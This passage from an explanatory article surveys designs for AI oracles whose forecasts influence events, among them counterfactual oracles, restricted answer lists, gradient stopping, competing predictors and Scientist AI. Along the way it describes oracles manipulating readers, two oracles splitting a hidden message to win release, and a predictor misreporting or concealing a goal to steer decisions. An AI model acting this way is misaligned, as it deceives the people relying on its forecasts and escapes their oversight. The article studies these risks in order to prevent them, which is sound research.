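For warnings, the counterfactual answer is often the useful one. In the earlier example of the security chief, the oracle would report the 30% chance of an attack without extra guards, and the chief would then add them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that forecasts of risks should be self-defeating in this way. It also proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning, so no real user loses an answer. The accuracy of the answers then depends on how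 well that model predicts what people do without them.

### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read and act on every answer, but the oracle can only choose from a list of answers that the designers are confident can't manipulate anyone. When the result is known, the designers reward the oracle for its chosen answer alone. If the question is which of several stocks will do best next week, the reward could run from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst.

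An oracle has to be rewarded for each question separately, because one that also gained from later questions could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. Two oracles could also split such a message between them. Suppose the designers consider any five-bit message safe, which allows 32 different answers, but need to choose among 1,024. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can check only the combined answer, both oracles could gain by each contributing half of a message that gets them released.

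For an election, 32 answers are enough to cover every whole-number vote share from 35% to 66%, but an oracle can still steer events with a short list of answers. An oracle that can say only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a bank will suffer a run may still start the run by saying "yes". Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which reading the answer doesn't change which answer is best. If voters react to the answer to "Who will win?" as they would to a forecast of 52%, the question is suitable when b = 0.3, because the favourite still wins, but not when b = −1.5, because she then gets 49%. So designers need to know roughly how people will react before they can tell whether a question is safe.

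### Learning from outcomes without learning to change them

To get forecasts that are still accurate after people read them, developers can train a model on what happens after publication. They then have to keep the training from rewarding influence. In the earlier example, publishing a forecast p gave an event the probability q = ap + (1 − a) × 0.6. As p rises, the expected Brier loss changes at the rate

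2(p − q) + a(1 − 2p).

The term 2(p − q) comes from the gap between the forecast and the event's probability, while a(1 − 2p) comes from the forecast's effect on the event and creates the incentive to exaggerate.

Models usually learn by following this rate of change, called the gradient, towards a lower loss. Developers can stop the gradient through the forecast's effect by having the program treat q as a fixed number when it calculates each adjustment, even though the forecast influences q. The term a(1 − 2p) then disappears, and the remaining gradient is zero only when p equals q, so training settles on the honest forecast of 60%. With a = 0.3, the full gradient would have led to 67.5%.

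Developers don't need to know the value of a to do this. They publish a forecast, observe the outcome, work out how the score would have changed with a slightly different forecast and the same outcome, adjust the model and repeat. Small adjustments can also work where people react strongly. With b = −1.5 in the vote-share example, replacing each forecast with the latest result makes the errors grow. If the forecaster instead moves a fifth of the way towards each result, the forecasts go from 52% to 51.4% and then 51.1%, and the error halves each time as the forecasts approach 50.8%.

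The method needs many similar events, and some common training methods undo it. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if a program tries different forecasts and reinforces those that score best, the scores include whatever the forecasts gained by changing events. Choosing the training settings that produce the highest total score has the same effect. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning therefore have to check which comparisons they reward.

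If several forecasts would each come true if published, as in the earlier bank and three-way race examples, the one the model settles on depends on where training starts. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than having the predictor pick the forecast that scores best, because nothing optimises the choice. But the starting point can still decide who wins an election, and an engineer may have set it without thinking about that. Perdomo's example of a calibrated forecast that was nearly useless is another reason not to treat self-consistency as the only goal.

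For human forecasters, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* suggests a simpler way to remove the reward for influence, which is to pay them a fixed salary and fine them if an audit finds that they misreported. But it is unclear how to fine an algorithm, and an auditor who doesn't know the true probability may find a false forecast just as plausible as an honest one.

### Forecasts for each option

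When one reader can decide the outcome, an oracle can give a separate forecast for each decision, as in the treaty example. For the security chief, it would report a 5% chance of an attack if the chief adds guards and a 30% chance otherwise. Both forecasts can be accurate, even though no single forecast could have been.

Scoring these forecasts is difficult because the reader chooses one option and nobody learns what would have happened under the others. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 how a forecaster can exploit this. In their example, which Hudson retells, option A has a 50% chance of a good result and option B has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster leads the reader to choose A and has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that A has only a 20% chance, the reader chooses B, and an honest forecast for B has an expected loss of 0.19. Lying about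 A lowers the forecaster's expected loss because B's result is easier to predict and nobody can check the forecast for A.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the reader always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove the oracle's incentive to misreport and steer the reader to a worse option. A rule could favour good outcomes, but the designer would then have to specify which outcomes are good, which is one of the hardest parts of making AI safe.

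One solution is to choose partly at random. Suppose that 1% of the time, a foundation takes the option that looks worse, and multiplies the forecaster's score by 100 when it does. On average, the forecast for that option then counts as much as if the foundation always took it. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that the forecaster's expected payoff is the same as from a separate market on each option, and that the foundation can still choose good options with high probability. Similarly, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that a research funder pay for both the project the oracle recommends and another drawn at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

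A foundation can tolerate an occasional poor grant, but a government can't let a bank fail at random to keep its forecaster honest. Choosing at random less often makes such outcomes rarer, but it also means that more decisions are needed before the scores provide much evidence about the rejected options. Randomising doesn't help at all if the forecaster has its own stake in the decision, according to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026). An AI agent has such a stake if, for example, it may act alone only when it reports high confidence, and it earns a reward for the task if it gets permission.

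### Two predictors that compete

Hudson's solution avoids most of the randomness by using at least two predictors. Each one forecasts the result of every option. The reader believes the most favourable forecast for each option, then chooses the option that looks best. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so one predictor's score can rise only if another's falls.

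In the example with options A and B, suppose both predictors give A a 20% chance and B its true 25%. The reader chooses B, and the predictors tie. If one of them reports the true 50% for A, the reader chooses A, and that predictor beats the other by 0.09. Both therefore have a reason to stop understating A. A predictor that overstates B's chance as 60% gets the reader to choose B, but then loses to a rival that reported 25%. A predictor also gains nothing by making the world more predictable, since that improves both predictors' accuracy equally.

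Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts, the reader takes the best option and every forecast for that option is honest. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules like this one guarantee this result. Forecasts for the rejected options can still be wrong, but not favourable enough to make the reader choose one of them. A reader who wants honest forecasts for several options can choose at random among only the acceptable ones, and so never has to take a terrible one.

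A forecast can also influence how someone carries out an option. In Hudson's example of a professor choosing where to have lunch, a forecast that they won't enjoy a restaurant might lead them to order something cheap there. Defining the options in more detail solves this problem. It makes the list longer, but each comparison can rule out half the list, so finding the best of 1,024 options takes about ten comparisons.

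The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Real predictors have different information and make mistakes. Two models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, and competition between them can't expose those.

Hudson's experiments partly address the first concern. Hudson tested two forms of competition in the artificial setting where ordinary training had taught small networks to manipulate a decision-maker. In one, a network competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, two different forecasts from the same network, made by randomly switching off some of its units, competed with each other. Under both, the forecasts became more accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving after those under ordinary training had levelled off.

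Hudson also tested networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the incentive to influence the choice. Competition between differing forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more completely than competition against a copy. This is encouraging because real predictors will differ, but nobody seems to have tried the method on forecasts of real events.

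### Predicting a world without AI

Hubinger and colleagues propose getting useful answers from a model that only predicts. They treat a large language model as a predictor of the text that people would collect from the world. A user supplies part of an observation, such as an article's title, date and web address, and the model predicts the rest. By choosing these details carefully, the user can get a prediction of what capable people would write in a particular situation.

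They tried this with GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. It wrote that no single solution existed when given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". When they presented the same title as a technical report from a research group, it at least appeared to attempt a solution. The example also shows a weakness of the method, since a report that claims to solve a problem may not solve it. A user can specify what people would observe, such as a newspaper report of an election result, but can't directly specify that the report is true.

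Self-fulfilling forecasts remain possible if the model predicts a future in which people read its answer. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking only about the past, which a forecast can't change. But a model might account for the fact that it will soon exist and assign higher probability to versions of the past that lead to its creation. They also consider a model that ignores all the consequences of its forecasts, but they don't know how to define every consequence or how to train such a model reliably. They conclude that users probably have to ask about worlds with no powerful AI systems.

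That restriction limits the method to work that people could do. Hubinger and colleagues hope this includes anything a highly capable group could achieve in perhaps five years, but they accept it won't work for much more advanced AI. Very unlikely descriptions are also risky, because the model may infer that something strange, such as a hostile AI, produced the observation. A prediction for a world without chatbots and AI forecasts could also get an election wrong, because real voters may consult them.

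### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed an oracle called Scientist AI in 2025. In their latest full account of it, from July 2026, they separate the system that makes predictions from the program that decides what to publish.

A program first rewrites most sources in the training data as records that someone made a claim, with the speaker and date. Only measurements, completed computations and proofs count as established facts. A pundit's statement that a candidate will win becomes evidence about the pundit and, indirectly, about the race. The aim is a model that estimates what is true instead of imitating people's statements, goals and deceptions.

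Developers then train a predictor to estimate how probable each statement is given the evidence. They train and select it only on this fixed data, to avoid rewarding it for influencing outcomes. If they later learn what a forecast led to, they can add this to the data for a future model, but only as an ordinary observation.

The predictor can still estimate how its own forecasts would affect the outcome. Before publishing anything, a separate program queries it for the result it predicts if people read a particular forecast. In the vote-share example with b = 0.3, the predictor would predict 52.6% after a forecast of 52%, and 52.9% after a forecast of 52.9%, so the program would publish 52.9%. If several forecasts would come true, the program chooses among them by written rules that people can inspect. If none would, it looks for the one with the smallest error. Another check compares the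 risks of harm from publishing and from withholding, and the system gives no prediction if publishing is too much more dangerous.

Choosing a forecast by a public rule is better than letting the choice depend on where training happened to start, because people can see and debate the rule. For a bank, the rule could be to publish the forecast that makes a run least likely. For the centrist who would get either 10% or 40% depending on the forecast, every rule favours someone. Withholding a forecast isn't neutral either, because if a service publishes forecasts for every bank except one, savers may guess that the missing bank is at risk of a run.

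The safety argument rests on a bound. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most

C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most R times C, or one in a million. Bengio and colleagues have not measured either number, but they argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training never rewards the harm.

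A capable predictor might still develop a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would then have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, which would increase its training error, or else its plan would show up in the explanations the system produces. This argument is incomplete because, as they accept, a model might have knowledge it can't express in words. It also doesn't cover unintentional mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several predictors. The design is mainly a set of requirements, with no finished method for rewriting the data.

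*AI Safety* (September 2026) uses the predictor to help supervise other AI systems. For example, if an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and another part of the system compares them with safety limits before allowing the installation. The paper adds independent checks so that safety doesn't depend on the predictor alone.

For election forecasts, the predictor would also need good evidence about b, how strongly voters react to a poll. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small test cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. These cases could teach a model that forecasts have effects, but they couldn't show how large b is, and experiments on people haven't settled that either.

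### One reader, a government or millions

A private user usually needs a separate forecast for each option. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a person learns that they have an 85% chance of divorce. It would be more useful to give them one forecast for marrying now and another for waiting a year. A company with many such users could eventually score both forecasts, because some users would marry now and others would wait. But those who wait may already have doubts, so the company would have to account for differences between the two groups. Polling research can't show how large the error from a single forecast would be, because one reader may ignore it or change the outcome completely.

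A government could use competing predictors to compare policies, and a counterfactual oracle to learn what will happen if it doesn't react. The counterfactual forecast may look inaccurate afterwards. In the security chief's case, it would be 25 points too high because the warning worked. Officials should judge the oracle by the cases in which nobody saw its answer. If they suspect that it might manipulate them, they can restrict it to a short list of answers.

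A counterfactual oracle is probably good enough for a two-way election forecast read by millions. The American experiment on policy polls implied a b of about 0.14, and the Swiss simulations implied values of about 0.2 to 0.6, which are probably too high. With these values, a forecast of 52% for a candidate would miss by 0.3 to 1.2 points, which is less than the margin of error of about three points in an ordinary poll of 1,000 people. The miss would usually be smaller in practice, because voters would have seen other polls anyway. If they already expected 51%, the forecast would change their expectations by one point instead of two, and the miss would be half as large.

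If the forecaster is wrong about the direction of voters' reaction, publishing the self-consistent forecast would produce a larger error than publishing the unadjusted one. Until researchers know whether b is positive in a given country, publishing the unadjusted forecast is safer.

Small errors in vote share matter more when the oracle reports a win probability. In the earlier race with a six-point margin of error, a gain of 0.6 points would raise the candidate's chance of winning from about 74% to about 80%. Races with several candidates could produce larger errors. If the centrist would get 31% without a forecast, publishing that number would raise her share to 40%, and the forecast would be wrong by nine points. Reactions that strong are probably rare. In the mock campaigns in six countries, seeing a poll lowered the third-placed party's share by only about one point.
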